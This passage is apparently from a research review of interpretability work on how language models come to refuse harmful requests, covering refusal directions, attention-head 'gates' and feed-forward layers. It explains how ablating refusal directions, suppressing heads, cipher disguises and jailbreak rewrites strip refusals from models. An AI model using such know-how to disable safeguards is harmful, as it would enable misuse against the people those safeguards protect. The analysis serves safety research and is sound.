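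Difference in means can find a direction that carries over from the base model to the trained models. Du and colleagues used it to find a direction that separates true statements from false ones, and the base model's direction worked about as well in the trained models as their own did. However, they used the same layer and token position for truthfulness in every version of Llama, whereas for refusal they picked whatever worked best in each version. The three Llama refusal directions therefore came from three different token positions. In Qwen and Gemma the positions matched, and adding the base model's refusal direction still worked poorly, so differences in position can't fully explain why it transfers badly.

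### Why both results can be true

Arditi and colleagues tested whether a base model's activations differ along the chat model's direction, while Du and colleagues tested whether the base model's own difference in means controls the trained model. The first can be true of a base model even if the second is not.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and the chat model refuses when the first is above 5. In the base model, harmful prompts average 2 higher than harmless ones on the first number and 10 higher on the second. The second number reflects something irrelevant to refusal, such as style. If the first number varies by only about 0.5 within each group, it separates the two groups almost perfectly. But the base model's difference in means is (2, 10), and its cosine with the chat model's direction, (1, 0), is only 0.20.

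Adding the base direction, (2, 10), to a harmless prompt in the chat model raises the first number by only 2, too little to cause a refusal. Removing it from a harmful prompt at (6, 0) leaves the first number at about 5.8, so the model still refuses.

There are also signs that models link harm to refusal before any alignment training. When Du and colleagues gave the base version of Llama prompts in a simple dialogue format, it refused 21% of the harmful ones. Adding the base model's own refusal direction raised its refusals of harmless prompts from 1% to 59%. They also cite Kissane and colleagues (2024), who had more success transferring the refusal direction the other way, from chat models to base models. Base models may have learned this link from refusals in their pretraining data.

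Meta trained Llama Instruct, and a different team separately trained the SFT version from the same base model. Removing the SFT version's refusal direction from Instruct still cut refusals from 98% to 36%. The two training runs therefore produced related directions, perhaps because both built on the same structure in the base model or because both taught similar refusal phrases.

### From base model to reinforcement learning

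*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) tracks the refusal direction through five released checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The checkpoints were the base model, the model after SFT, the model after DPO, one from the reinforcement learning stage, and the final Instruct model. The reinforcement learning rewarded answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems. At each checkpoint, Labunets extracted a direction using 60 harmful prompts and measured how much removing it lowered the refusal rate.

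Removing the direction had almost no effect in the base model. After SFT, the model refused nearly all the prompts, and removing the direction prevented some of those refusals. Removing it had a much larger effect after DPO, and the effect remained large in the later checkpoints. From SFT onwards, the direction at every layer pointed almost the same way as the final model's, unlike the base model's direction.

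SFT therefore seems to establish the direction, and later training seems to make refusal depend on it more. In Llama, removing the SFT version's own direction lowered refusals only from 99% to 79%, while the same test on Instruct lowered them from 98% to 1%. These results are consistent with that account but support it only weakly, because the two versions come from separate training runs.

Labunets calls the OLMo comparison descriptive because the checkpoints also differ in their training data and number of updates. The result for the base model is particularly weak evidence that it has no refusal direction, because the model rarely refuses and removing a direction could prevent almost no refusals. Adding the direction, as Du and colleagues did with Llama, would have been a fairer test.

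### How the wording of refusals shapes the direction

Labunets also proposes a reason why one direction controls so much of refusal. Refusals in training data often begin with the same word, such as "I". Training a model to begin with "I" pushes the last layer's activation towards the output embedding of "I", whatever the prompt is about. If most refusals start that way, training pushes the activations for prompts about bombs, fraud and poison in nearly the same direction.

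Labunets measured how concentrated the result is with a quantity called stable rank:

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

The σ's are the singular values of a matrix in which each row is one harmful prompt's activation minus the average harmless activation. They measure the matrix's strength along a series of perpendicular directions, and σ₁ is the largest. If four prompts all have the row (3, 0), the squared singular values are 36 and 0, so the stable rank is 1. If two rows are (3, 0) and two are (0, 3), the squared values are 18 and 18, so the stable rank is 2. Removing the first direction would then leave half of the prompts unaffected.

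In the final OLMo model, the stable rank was between about 1 and 3 for sets of 60 harmful prompts, so a few directions dominated. The low value is partly an effect of the measure, because stable rank stays low when harmful prompts as a group lie far from the harmless average, even if the prompts differ from each other in many smaller ways.

The stable rank of the training targets is 1 divided by the share of refusals that begin with the most common opening word. It is 1.25 if 80% of refusals begin with "I", and 16 if there are 16 equally common openings. Labunets predicted that more varied openings would spread refusal over more directions and make removing any one direction less effective.

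One test of the explanation applied single, tiny training steps to the finished model. Steps that made the first word of a refusal more likely moved middle-layer activations along the refusal direction, while steps that favoured the first word of a non-refusing answer or a random English word moved them the opposite way. This shows that further refusal training pushes activations along the existing direction, but a test on a finished model can't show whether the same kind of push created that direction.

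Labunets tested the effect of wording more directly by fine-tuning the finished model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using refusals with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different opening words. Labunets then compared the resulting models, each at the first checkpoint where it refused at least 60% of the questions. With more varied openings, the stable rank was higher and removing a single direction prevented fewer refusals. Across all of training, removing it lowered the refusal rate by at most 55 percentage points with 8 openings and 37.5 points with 16.

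A single direction may thus dominate partly because the wording in the training data is repetitive, and not only because of something about harm. The evidence comes from only one small model, which had learned to refuse before the experiment. Labunets left open whether removing several directions at once would cancel the benefit of varied wording.

### Models that match after SFT and then diverge

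A refusal direction measured at one point in training may not predict how well the model's refusals survive the next stage. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of an OLMo 2 1B model that was 49 billion tokens into its training. They trained each copy on another 500 million tokens of a single kind, such as web pages, maths or safety text. The safety text contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts. All six then went through the same SFT, which included examples of refusals, and the same DPO on general preference data.

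After SFT, the copy trained on safety text refused 88.2% of harmful requests and the copy trained on web pages refused 89.5%. Although DPO was not about safety, it then lowered the refusal rate by 24.0 percentage points in the safety copy and 32.2 points in the web copy. Reinforcement learning on a simple arithmetic task also lowered the refusal rate. Both copies learned the task equally well, but the rate fell by 6.1 points in the safety copy and 16.9 points in the web copy.

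The order of the training data also affected how much refusal the model lost during DPO. Lu and colleagues trained two more copies of the model on the same safety text and filtered web text, but in opposite orders. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the refusal rate fell 2.6 points during DPO in the copy trained on the safety text last and 12.7 points in the copy trained on it first.

These results differ from those for the released OLMo checkpoints, where refusal depended more strongly on the direction after DPO. The amount of pretraining probably explains much of the difference. When Lu and colleagues repeated their experiment on a model pretrained on about 4 trillion tokens, the web copy still refused 99.7% of prompts from AdvBench, which Labunets also used, after DPO. The advantage of the safety text almost disappeared in that model, so this effect may be small in commercial models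 unless safety text makes up a larger share of their late pretraining.

Lu and colleagues mainly measured refusal rates. They also measured activations along a refusal direction, but these did not clearly separate the safety copy from the web copy. DPO changed the weights of both copies by about the same amount. The safety copy's refusals were more durable, but neither its behaviour after SFT nor its activations along a single direction explained why. Better recognition of harm may not be the reason, because after DPO the safety copy also more often refused harmless requests that looked dangerous.

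### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

If training connects an existing harm signal to refusal, the two should be separable inside a trained model, as the weak relation between the harm and refusal directions in GPT-OSS suggested. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence. It includes harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses, which most comparisons leave out. Activations at the last token of the user's request grouped by whether the request was harmful, while those at the last token of the chat template, just before the response, grouped by whether the model refused.

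Zhao, Huang and colleagues extracted one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request made the model treat the request as harmful. Adding the refusal direction tended to produce a refusal without changing how the model classified the request. They also found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely affected its harmfulness signal, so this training seems to stop the signal from triggering refusal.

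Experiments with adversarial suffixes, strings of apparently meaningless text that make a model comply with a harmful request, also suggest that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. Arditi and colleagues found that one such string reduced activation along the refusal direction in Qwen 1.8B almost to the level seen with harmless prompts. They contrast this with an earlier finding by Zou and colleagues (2023) that such strings did not significantly change the representation of harmfulness.

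The separation may also explain part of the poor transfer in Llama. Du and colleagues took the base model's direction from the fourth-to-last token of the prompt, which was probably at or near the end of the user's request, and the Instruct model's direction from the last token. They may therefore have compared a direction closer to harmfulness in the base model with one closer to refusal in the Instruct model.

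### Several directions in the shift from safety training

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, found further directions by comparing a model's activations before and after safety training. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts that use tricks such as fictional framing to get past a model's safeguards. The training lowered the average harmfulness of its responses to jailbreaks from 0.65 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. For each layer, they then fitted the linear map that best predicted the new activations from the old ones:

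x_after ≈ W x_before + b

If training had changed nothing, W would be the identity matrix I, so W − I describes how the change depends on the input. Pan and colleagues split W − I into perpendicular components and ranked them by size. They left out b, which holds any shift common to all prompts, like the offset Lee and colleagues described in GPT-2.

After SFT, one component was enough to describe the shift in each of the first ten layers. Later layers needed more components, and the number peaked around layer 20. In the later layers, the largest component was a good predictor of whether the trained model would refuse, and removing layer 25's largest component eliminated refusal.

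Smaller components responded to features of particular jailbreaks. At layer 14, one responded to words such as "imagine" and "hypothetical" and worked against refusal. Another responded to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-play jailbreaks, and slightly favoured refusal. A third responded to prompts that combine an imaginary scenario with an instruction to begin the answer cheerfully. Removing the third component stopped the model from refusing that type of jailbreak but did not affect its refusals of other types.

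The selectivity of that effect is good evidence that refusal can depend on more than one direction. The interpretations of the components are less certain because Pan and colleagues illustrate them mainly with one prompt they wrote themselves. Some of what the model learned also seems superficial. After training on 80 examples of each type of jailbreak, it still answered 42% of harmful prompts that another model had reworded to avoid the cues, compared with at most 12% for the other types of jailbreak.

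The starting model had already gone through alignment training, so the shift shows how a model extends refusal to disguised requests, not how it first learns to refuse. Pan and colleagues note that abilities the model already has, such as recognising toxic content, may not appear in the shift. Training could therefore produce several new directions and still reuse an older harm signal.

### Whether safety has a subspace of its own

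If safety occupied a few directions of its own, developers could protect those directions during later fine-tuning, or filter harmful changes out of an update. To test this idea, Ponkshe and colleagues subtracted the base model's weights from the aligned model's and found the directions in which this alignment update was largest. They then fine-tuned the aligned model on maths problems or on harmful answers, and kept only the part of each new update that lay in those directions.

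The updates from harmful training and maths training overlapped with the alignment directions to about the same extent, and no more than with random directions. If the alignment directions were specific to safety, the two kinds of training should have used them differently. Keeping the alignment directions generally made maths training more effective and harmful training more harmful than keeping the same number of random ones, though the differences could be small. In Llama-3.2 1B, with three quarters of the directions kept, harmfulness was 3.66 out of 5 for the alignment directions and 3.56 for random ones. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any training along the alignment directions has a large effect on behaviour.

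They also fine-tuned models on maths data with 20% harmful examples mixed in, and tried to filter out the harm by removing the alignment directions from the weight update. This reduced harmfulness no faster than removing random directions did, and it reduced maths ability more. Directions from a separate round of safety training worked no better. When they compared the weight updates from safety, harmful and useful training, the safety and harmful updates were never the most similar pair, although one might expect them to act on the same directions with opposite signs.

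This is strong evidence against defences that try to sort weight changes into safe and harmful parts, but much weaker evidence against the existence of a refusal direction in activations. Every layer writes to the residual stream, so changes to many different weights can contribute to the same direction there. A direction can also control refusal without being used only for safety.

Ponkshe and colleagues also looked at activations and found that harmful and helpful prompts occupy overlapping regions. But activations have thousands of dimensions, so two groups of prompts can overlap in nearly all of them and still differ reliably along one, which is enough for a probe or a refusal direction to separate them.

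These results suggest that in many chat models, refusal depends mainly on one direction, which SFT brings into use and later training can preserve. That direction does not contain all of a model's safety, because harmfulness and refusal can vary separately, some jailbreaks involve other directions, and models with similar refusal rates can lose their refusals at different speeds. Base models already contain much of the information about harm that the refusal direction depends on, but some component, possibly a small set of attention heads, still has to carry that information to the point where the response begins.

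## Attention heads that connect harmful content to refusal

Refusal depends on attention heads to carry information about harm to the last token of the prompt, where the response begins. This doesn't imply that alignment training changes those heads, or that any single head is indispensable.

Researchers have found attention heads that influence refusal in many finished models. A single head usually has little effect on what a model writes, though, and comparisons with base models suggest that training changes the heads less than it changes the feed-forward layers that use their output.

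### Scoring a head by the effect of removing it

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, scored heads by how much the model's next-token probabilities change without them. For a harmful query q and a head h, the score is

score(q, h) = KL(p(q) ‖ p(q without h))

Suppose a model would begin its answer with "I" with probability 0.9 and "Sure" with probability 0.1. If removing a head changes these probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, the score is 0.23. If removing it changes them to 0.88 and 0.12, the score is 0.002. Scoring the heads this way took about 6 GPU hours, compared with an estimated 850 for generating full responses with each head removed in turn.

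The score doesn't record the direction of the change. A head whose removal raised the probability of "I" to 0.99 would score 0.14 even though the model had become more likely to refuse. Zhou and colleagues argue that an aligned model refuses so consistently that any deviation probably leads away from refusal.

Zhou and colleagues disabled attention heads in two ways. One makes a head attend equally to every earlier token, so that it can't pick out the words that matter. The other leaves the head's attention pattern alone and shrinks its output almost to zero. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, equalizing the attention of a single high-scoring head was enough to make the model answer many queries it had previously refused. When the researchers chose heads for a whole dataset instead of for each query, equalizing the heads' attention removed most refusals, while shrinking their outputs made almost no difference.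 The researchers conclude that these heads matter because they extract information about harm from the prompt.

The comparison is somewhat unclear because a head that attends equally to all tokens still produces output, so some of the lost refusals could come from misleading output instead of missing information. Replacing each head's output with its average on harmless requests, as Li and colleagues did for neurons, would help separate these effects. The two methods also identified almost entirely different heads.

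Zhou and colleagues also looked at where the heads come from. The chat models Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B share a base model, and their ten highest-scoring heads overlapped considerably. In a more direct test, they replaced Llama-2-7B-Chat's attention weights with the base model's and kept its other weights. The resulting model was almost as safe as the original chat model.

This result agrees with Zong and colleagues' finding that transplanting attention weights from a safety-trained model transferred few refusals. It also supports the idea that refusal can depend on attention heads that alignment training hardly changed.

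### Four models that detect the same topic but respond differently

The information a model has about a topic doesn't determine how it responds. Frank (2026) studied this in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, using questions that are politically sensitive in China. These questions aren't harmful in the usual sense, but models from different developers handle them very differently, which makes them useful for separating detection from response.

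Human reviewers labelled 32 Chinese-language answers from each of four models. An answer could have more than one label. The table compares the labels with the accuracy of a linear probe that distinguished sensitive questions from matched controls.

| Model | Probe accuracy on held-out topics | Accurate answers | Propaganda | Evasion | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.0% | 3% | 94% | 12% | 0% |
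| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 93.8% | 0% | 78% | 41% | 0% |
| GLM-4-9B | 94.8% | 88% | 0% | 3% | 12% |
| Phi-4-mini | 99.0% | 34% | 9% | 59% | 0% |

The probe did equally well on Qwen and Phi, although Qwen mostly repeated propaganda and Phi mostly evaded the question. Frank calls the step between detection and response "routing".

The accuracies in the table come from topics that the probe had not seen in training. This matters because Frank had 48 prompts, while each activation in a model such as Qwen3-8B contains 4,096 numbers. With so many more numbers than prompts, a linear classifier can fit almost any labels. For example, if three prompts have activations (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) and are randomly assigned the labels +1, −1 and +1, a probe with weights (1, −1, 1) classifies all three correctly. Copying the labels into the weights would work for any other labels too, so the perfect score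 is not evidence of anything about the prompts.

In the real model, too, probes reached 100% accuracy on the prompts used to train them, even when Frank shuffled the labels at random. They also reached 100% when separating questions about food from questions about technology. On held-out prompts, accuracy fell to about 50% (chance) with shuffled labels, but was between 73% and 100% with the true labels across eight models.

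Holding out a whole topic is a stricter test. A probe might be trained on questions about Tibet, Xinjiang, Hong Kong and other topics, then tested on questions about Tiananmen Square. It can't succeed by memorising features of one topic, so success means the sensitive topics have something in common.

However, the common feature may be a reference to China rather than political sensitivity. The sensitive questions were all about China and the controls were about other places, so a probe that had only learned to recognise China might also do well on a new topic. Harmless questions about Chinese food or geography would help rule this out. The published accuracies are also best cases, because Frank picked the best layer for each model after seeing the results. Averaged over a band of layers chosen in advance, accuracy was 78.8% for GLM-4 and 83.3% for Phi.

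In Qwen3-8B, the direction for political sensitivity also appears to carry information about the topic. When Frank removed this direction, the model stopped refusing, but 39% of its responses described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen. None of the other three models tested described the wrong event.

### Searching for a gate in Qwen3-8B

If detection and response are separate, some components must connect them. In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) searched the 1,152 attention heads of Qwen3-8B for these components. Frank proposes that a "gate" head in the middle of the network reads the sensitive content and starts a process towards refusal, which later "amplifier" heads strengthen.

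The experiments compared pairs of matched questions, such as "What happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989?" and the same question about the Berlin Wall. Frank first explored 24 pairs, then tested the findings on 120.

The first method, output attribution, measures how much each head directly pushes the output towards refusal. Frank took the average output embedding of several refusal tokens and subtracted the embedding of the first meaningful word of the model's answer to the control question. A head's contribution is the dot product of its output with the resulting direction, apart from a correction for normalisation. For example, if a head outputs (0.3, 0.1) and the direction is (1, −1), it contributes 0.2. Each head's score is its contribution on the sensitive question minus its contribution on the control.

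The highest-scoring heads were near the end of the network. Head 17 in layer 17, which later became the candidate for the gate, ranked only 292nd on the 120 pairs and contributed less than 1% of the total. Output attribution can miss such a head because it leaves out effects that pass through later components.

The second method, directional intervention, changes a head's output along the direction that separates sensitive questions from controls. Frank subtracted five times the head's component along that direction, so a component of 2 became −8. This is a stronger change than removing the component, because it reverses and enlarges it. Frank then checked whether the model became more likely to answer the sensitive question with the answer it had given to the control. Head 7 in layer 22 had the largest effect, closing 8.8% of the gap between the two questions. Head 17 in layer 17 ranked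 sixth, closing 1.8%.

The third method, activation interchange, is a form of activation patching that swaps a head's activations between the two questions. Let ℓ(s) be the average negative log-probability per token of the control answer after the sensitive question, and ℓ(c) the same quantity after the control question. The gap between them is ℓ(s) − ℓ(c). Two quantities measure the effect of swapping:

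necessity = [ℓ(s) − ℓ(s with the head's control activations)] / gap

sufficiency = [ℓ(c with the head's sensitive activations) − ℓ(c)] / gap

Suppose ℓ(s) is 3 and ℓ(c) is 1, so the gap is 2. If inserting the control activations lowers ℓ(s) to 2.98, necessity is 1%. If inserting the sensitive activations raises ℓ(c) to 1.006, sufficiency is 0.3%. A head with both effects is a candidate for the gate. A head with necessity but little sufficiency is more likely to be an amplifier, which strengthens a signal it can't start on its own.

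Frank ran this test on the ten heads with the largest effects in the second method. Head 17 in layer 17 had the best combined result, with a necessity of 1.13% and a sufficiency of 0.34%. These effects are tiny but unlikely to be due to chance. Frank flipped the signs of the results for random sets of pairs 10,000 times, and this never produced a combined result as large as the original for any of the ten heads. Frank did not test the other 1,142 heads, so a stronger gate could be among them.

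The fourth method, knockout, sets the gate's output to zero and measures whether later heads contribute less to refusal. Five of the six later heads contributed less.

| Later head | Change in contribution towards refusal after knockout |
|---|---|
| Layer 22, head 7 | −0.0280 |
| Layer 23, head 2 | −0.0197 |
| Layer 22, head 5 | −0.0057 |
| Layer 22, head 4 | −0.0039 |
| Layer 23, head 3 | −0.0024 |
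| Layer 22, head 6 | +0.0183 |

The sixth head's contribution rose, cancelling almost a third of the combined reduction in the other five. As a control on 20 pairs, Frank knocked out ten randomly chosen heads at similar depths. This reduced the later heads' contributions by 3.9% on average and by at most 7.7%, compared with 10.5% when the gate was knocked out.

The heads' attention patterns fit their proposed roles. On sensitive questions, the gate attended mainly to the sensitive word, while on controls it attended to punctuation. The amplifiers attended mostly to formatting and position tokens, as expected if they were strengthening a signal the gate had already written.

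### What the gate might be carrying

A head that only copied the topic could pass several of these tests. The control answer is the beginning of an answer about, say, the Berlin Wall, so even an uncensored model would be unlikely to give it after a question about Tiananmen Square. Much of the gap therefore probably comes from the change of topic, and swapping the activations of a head that carries the word "Tiananmen" would close some of it.

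This could make the gate's role in routing look larger or smaller than it is. If most of the gap is unrelated to policy, then 1% of the whole gap might be a larger share of the policy-related part. But the 1% could also consist entirely of information about the topic. Repeating the interchange with pairs of harmless questions, such as one about the Berlin Wall and one about the French Revolution, would show how large an effect the head has when there is no policy to apply.

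Qwen3-8B also rarely refused the questions in the larger set. It refused 9 of the 120, eight of them about Tiananmen, according to an automated count, but two human raters counted 22 and 44 refusals. Most of the pairs therefore compare an ordinary answer with an evasive, slanted or factual one, and only some involve refusal.

The result for Qwen may not apply to harmful requests either. In the companion study, Frank found that the directions for political sensitivity and for harm were almost at right angles in Qwen3-8B, with cosines of at most 0.06, so the model could use different heads for the two kinds of content.

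### Phi and Gemma

Frank applied the same four methods to Phi-4-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, and to Google's Gemma-2-2B.

| Model | Candidate gate | Necessity | Sufficiency | Later heads weakened by knockout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Layer 17, head 17 | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | Layer 13, head 7 | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Layer 13, head 2 | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

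The effects were larger in these smaller models. In both of them, the same head also ranked first in the directional intervention, whereas in Qwen the two methods produced different top candidates.

The later heads fit the account less well. In Phi, head 13 in layer 16 contributed more to refusal after the knockout, although Frank elsewhere describes it as the model's top amplifier. An amplifier that depended on the gate should have contributed less. Some later heads may compensate when the gate stops working, or they may receive the signal by another route.

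### From internal effects to written responses

A change in a head's contribution matters for safety only if it changes what the model writes. Frank tested whether such changes affect how Phi-4-mini responds to harmful requests. Human raters labelled 33 responses per condition without knowing which condition each came from. The model refused all 33 times without intervention, 32 times with an intervention on the gate alone, and 30 times with an intervention on either five heads in layer 13 or seven in layer 16. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

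Intervening on ten heads spread over several layers had a much larger effect, leaving 8 refusals out of 33. Intervening on 26 heads left 14. The larger group's smaller effect is odd, and the experiment did not test ten random heads, so general damage to the model may explain part of the drop. In Gemma, a similar intervention on groups of heads reduced refusals only from 30 out of 30 to 29, by an automated count.

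Frank found better evidence for the gate in Phi by disguising prompts with a simple substitution cipher. Phi mostly treated the disguised prompts as puzzles instead of refusing, and the gate's effect on the internal signal almost disappeared. When Frank inserted the gate's activation from the undisguised version of each prompt, an automated classifier counted 58 refusals out of 120, up from none. The gate's activation can therefore help trigger refusal in Phi, even though the model still refuses undisguised requests without the gate. The same experiment on Qwen produced no refusals, even with activations from ten heads.

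These results for Phi make sense if several components can each start a refusal. Removing one then has little effect because the others still work, and when none of them is working, restoring one can be enough to produce a refusal. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvo*, found similar redundancy among feed-forward neurons. They searched the same model several times for a small set of neurons that could produce refusals on its own, and the sets they found shared only 26% of their neurons on average.

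Frank found that the feed-forward layers also supplied about 23% of the direct push towards refusal on the varied set of 120 questions in Qwen, and about 61% on questions about a single topic. In an interchange test that measured effects along the sensitivity direction, the most influential feed-forward layers had several times the effect of the gate, partly because a feed-forward layer is much larger than a head. Frank did not trace which neurons or features were responsible.

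### Nine further models and a stronger abstract

Frank also screened nine other models, with up to 72 billion parameters, using the first three methods. The best candidate head in each had a necessity between 1.0% and 4.7%. But the screen ranked heads by the sum of necessity and sufficiency, so a head could rank first with no sufficiency. Frank did not run knockouts on these models or test their written responses.

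The candidates also depended on how Frank searched. In Llama-3.2-3B, the best candidate moved from layer 13 to layer 27 when the number of pairs increased from 16 to 120. In Llama-3.3-70B, one screen identified a head in layer 77 and another identified a head in layer 26. In all four pairs of models that Frank compared, the largest effect of changing a single head was smaller in the larger model. In Qwen2.5, it was 0.906 in the 7-billion-parameter version and 0.016 in the 72-billion-parameter version. This is consistent with larger models using more heads to do the same work, but the screens don't show that the same kind of circuit exists in all of the models.

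The conference abstract of *How Alignment Routes* described the gate as "causally necessary" and reported the same pattern in all twelve models. The October 2026 version claims a gate and amplifiers only in the three models that went through all four tests, and describes the heads in the other nine as candidates. It also calls the gate a trigger that can't produce refusal without later components. These weaker claims fit the evidence better, especially since Phi refused 32 of 33 harmful requests without its gate.

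### Groups of heads that respond to harmful words

Intervening on groups of heads produces larger effects. In *From Detection to Refusal*, Chu, Sun and Weng (2026) studied six chat models using pairs of requests that differ by one word, such as instructions for making a "bomb" or a "model". They looked for detection heads by measuring how much more each head attended from the prompt's last token to the harmful word than to its harmless replacement. They looked for refusal heads separately, by measuring how strongly each head's output pointed along a refusal direction while the model wrote its response.

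Swapping only the detection heads' output between the harmful and harmless versions of a request tested whether the two groups of heads are connected. In five of the models, inserting the harmless version's output into the harmful request closed 19.5% to 34.6% of the difference in the refusal heads' contribution, and the reverse swap produced 39.4% to 70.6% of the difference. In Llama-3-8B, the effects were smaller, at 0.7% and 18.2%.

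These percentages measure the activity of refusal heads, whereas Frank's necessity and sufficiency measure the probability of an answer, so the two aren't comparable. This design has the advantages of using harmful requests and a measure that depends less on whether the model goes on to discuss the right topic. But it can't show that the heads detect harm itself. They might attend to any distinctive noun in the relevant position, and refusal would follow only when later layers recognised the noun as dangerous.

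Feed-forward neurons appear to connect the detection heads to the refusal heads. When Chu and colleagues removed neurons whose output pointed along the refusal direction, the refusal heads weakened even more than when they removed the detection heads. Strengthening the best combination of components for each model raised the average share of safe responses to one type of jailbreak from 43.2% to 69.7%. But five of the six models also refused harmless requests that sounded dangerous more often.

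### What alignment training changes

Neither Chu and colleagues nor Frank could show whether training created the heads' roles, because both studied finished models. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) compared 18 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The models came from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and had 1 to 27 billion parameters.

They treated each layer's attention update and feed-forward update separately and asked two questions about each. Can a linear probe tell from the update whether the prompt is harmful? And does adding the update to the residual stream make refusal more likely? To answer the second, they projected the residual stream onto the vocabulary before and after each update, and calculated

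refusal score = log Σ exp(logits of refusal tokens) − log Σ exp(logits of compliance tokens)

With one token of each kind, the score is the difference between their logits. Suppose a feed-forward update raises the score from 1 to 3 on a harmful prompt and from 1 to 1.5 on a harmless one. It writes 2 towards refusal on the harmful prompt and 0.5 on the harmless one, so its harm-selective writing is the difference, 1.5.

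In every model, before and after instruction tuning, probes detected harm more easily in attention updates than in feed-forward updates, especially in early layers. Training did not generally make harm easier to detect in either, but harm-selective refusal writing by feed-forward layers increased in all 18 pairs. The median share of their positive writing that came from the last quarter of the network rose from 23% to 64%. Attention's net writing increased in only 12 pairs, and by much less, and its updates still largely cancelled each other out.

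Weng and colleagues checked whether the feed-forward layers had simply started to write more strongly in every direction. They compared writing towards refusal tokens with writing towards 16 sets of control words. The ratio of refusal to control writing rose from 1.10 to 4.20 for feed-forward layers, so training had made their writing much more specific to refusal. The ratio for attention rose from 0.77 to 1.63.

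This supports the view that attention heads pass on information about harm and feed-forward layers learn to turn it into refusal. Interventions on instruction-tuned models also support this view. Changing attention in earlier layers shifted the refusal score. Restoring the later feed-forward updates to their original values removed much of this shift, while restoring the later attention updates removed substantially less.

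Some of the contrast may come from how it was measured. Projection onto the vocabulary is least reliable in early layers, where attention's contribution was strongest, so the method could miss refusal signals that heads produce in a form that only later layers can use. Frank's gate would be one example, since its direct effect on the output is below 1%. The main comparison also used different prompt formats for base and instruction-tuned models, but when Weng and colleagues repeated it with identical inputs for six model pairs, the feed-forward layers still contributed more towards refusal after training.

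This result agrees with the swap experiment by Zhou and colleagues, in which the chat model kept nearly all its safety when given the base model's attention weights. Training may therefore teach the model a new use for information that its heads already supplied. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, the refusal "gate" is a direction in the residual stream, not a head. Its cosine similarity with its precursor from before post-training was 0.155, about twice the value expected by chance. The paper describes the gate as newly constructed, with a weak precursor.

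### Heads that keep responding when refusal fails

If attention heads deliver information about harm and other components use it, refusal could fail even when the information arrives. Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, looked for evidence of this in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They paired harmful requests that the model refused with rewritten versions that it answered. About 10,000 rewriting attempts produced only 378 pairs for Llama-2 and 176 for Llama-3.

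Researchers measured how strongly each attention head contributed to the refusal direction on harmless requests, refused requests and rewritten requests. In Llama-3, 80 of the 416 heads they examined distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones and responded similarly whether or not the model refused. Another 21, mainly in the earliest layers, became much less active when refusal failed, and 17, mainly in middle layers, became more active. In Llama-2, these three groups contained 43, 20 and 19 heads.

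Suppressing the early heads eliminated most of both models' refusals of ordinary harmful requests, while suppressing the same number of random heads had little effect. Losing these heads' contribution is therefore usually enough to prevent refusal, though Yin and colleagues don't claim that refusal always fails this way.

The paper presents the 17 and 19 heads that became more active as an important source of the surviving harm signal. But attributing the activity to individual tokens showed that the increase came from the text added around the harmful request. The words of the request itself had about the same effect on these heads as on the suppressed ones. The more active heads may be responding to unusual or manipulative wording, and putting the same text around a harmless request would test this. The heads whose activity stayed the same are better evidence that the model still detects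 harm.

The refusal signal also weakens when refusal fails. In the middle layers, average activity along the refusal direction was 44% lower in Llama-2 and 28% lower in Llama-3 for the altered requests than for the originals. Suppressing the heads that had become more active reduced the remaining activity by only another 18% and 14%, respectively, so most of it came from other parts of the model.

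Yin and colleagues next built a detector that uses the model's internal activations and needs no further training. On ten sets of harmful and harmless prompts, it usually separated the two better than the model's own refusals did. The largest difference was for Gemma-2B on SALAD-Bench, a set of adversarial prompts. The F1 score, which combines missed detections and false alarms, was 0.976 for the detector and 0.270 for the model's refusals. Because the detector used a wider selection of components than the robust heads, its success shows that information distinguishing harmful from harmless prompts is still present somewhere in the model, but not that it is in those heads.

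Weng and colleagues found a related pattern in six reasoning models. Harm remained readable while the models worked through a request, but strong writing towards refusal appeared only when the visible answer began. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) examined sudden losses of refusal in reasoning models and found that a small fraction of heads pushed against refusal. A head can therefore make refusal less likely either by pushing against it or by failing to pass on information about harm.

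The harm signal that survives training to comply can also be read from single attention heads. In *AISA*, Song, Xie and Yin (2026) trained linear probes at 15 positions in each layer of an "uncensored" Llama-3.1-8B, which its developers had fine-tuned to be as helpful as possible without safety constraints. Probes on the outputs of individual heads were the least accurate on average, but those on the best heads were the most accurate of all. Information about harmful intent is very unevenly distributed between heads, and averaging over them would hide this.

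For more than 45% of harmful prompts, the uncensored model also refused or gave only slightly helpful answers. Song and colleagues suggest that it learned to recognize harmful prompts in pretraining. The developers may instead have started from a version of Llama that had already gone through safety training, and fine-tuning for helpfulness may have removed only part of the effect. Running the same probes on the base model would help distinguish these explanations.

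## Comparing a model's features before and after chat training

Feature dictionaries learn their own units, called latents, from a model's activations, whereas the architecture defines neurons and attention heads. Learning latents requires no labels, while a refusal direction depends on which prompts a researcher labels as harmful. Researchers work out afterwards what each latent responds to. Training one dictionary on a base model and its chat version together can also help researchers find latents that matter in only one of them.

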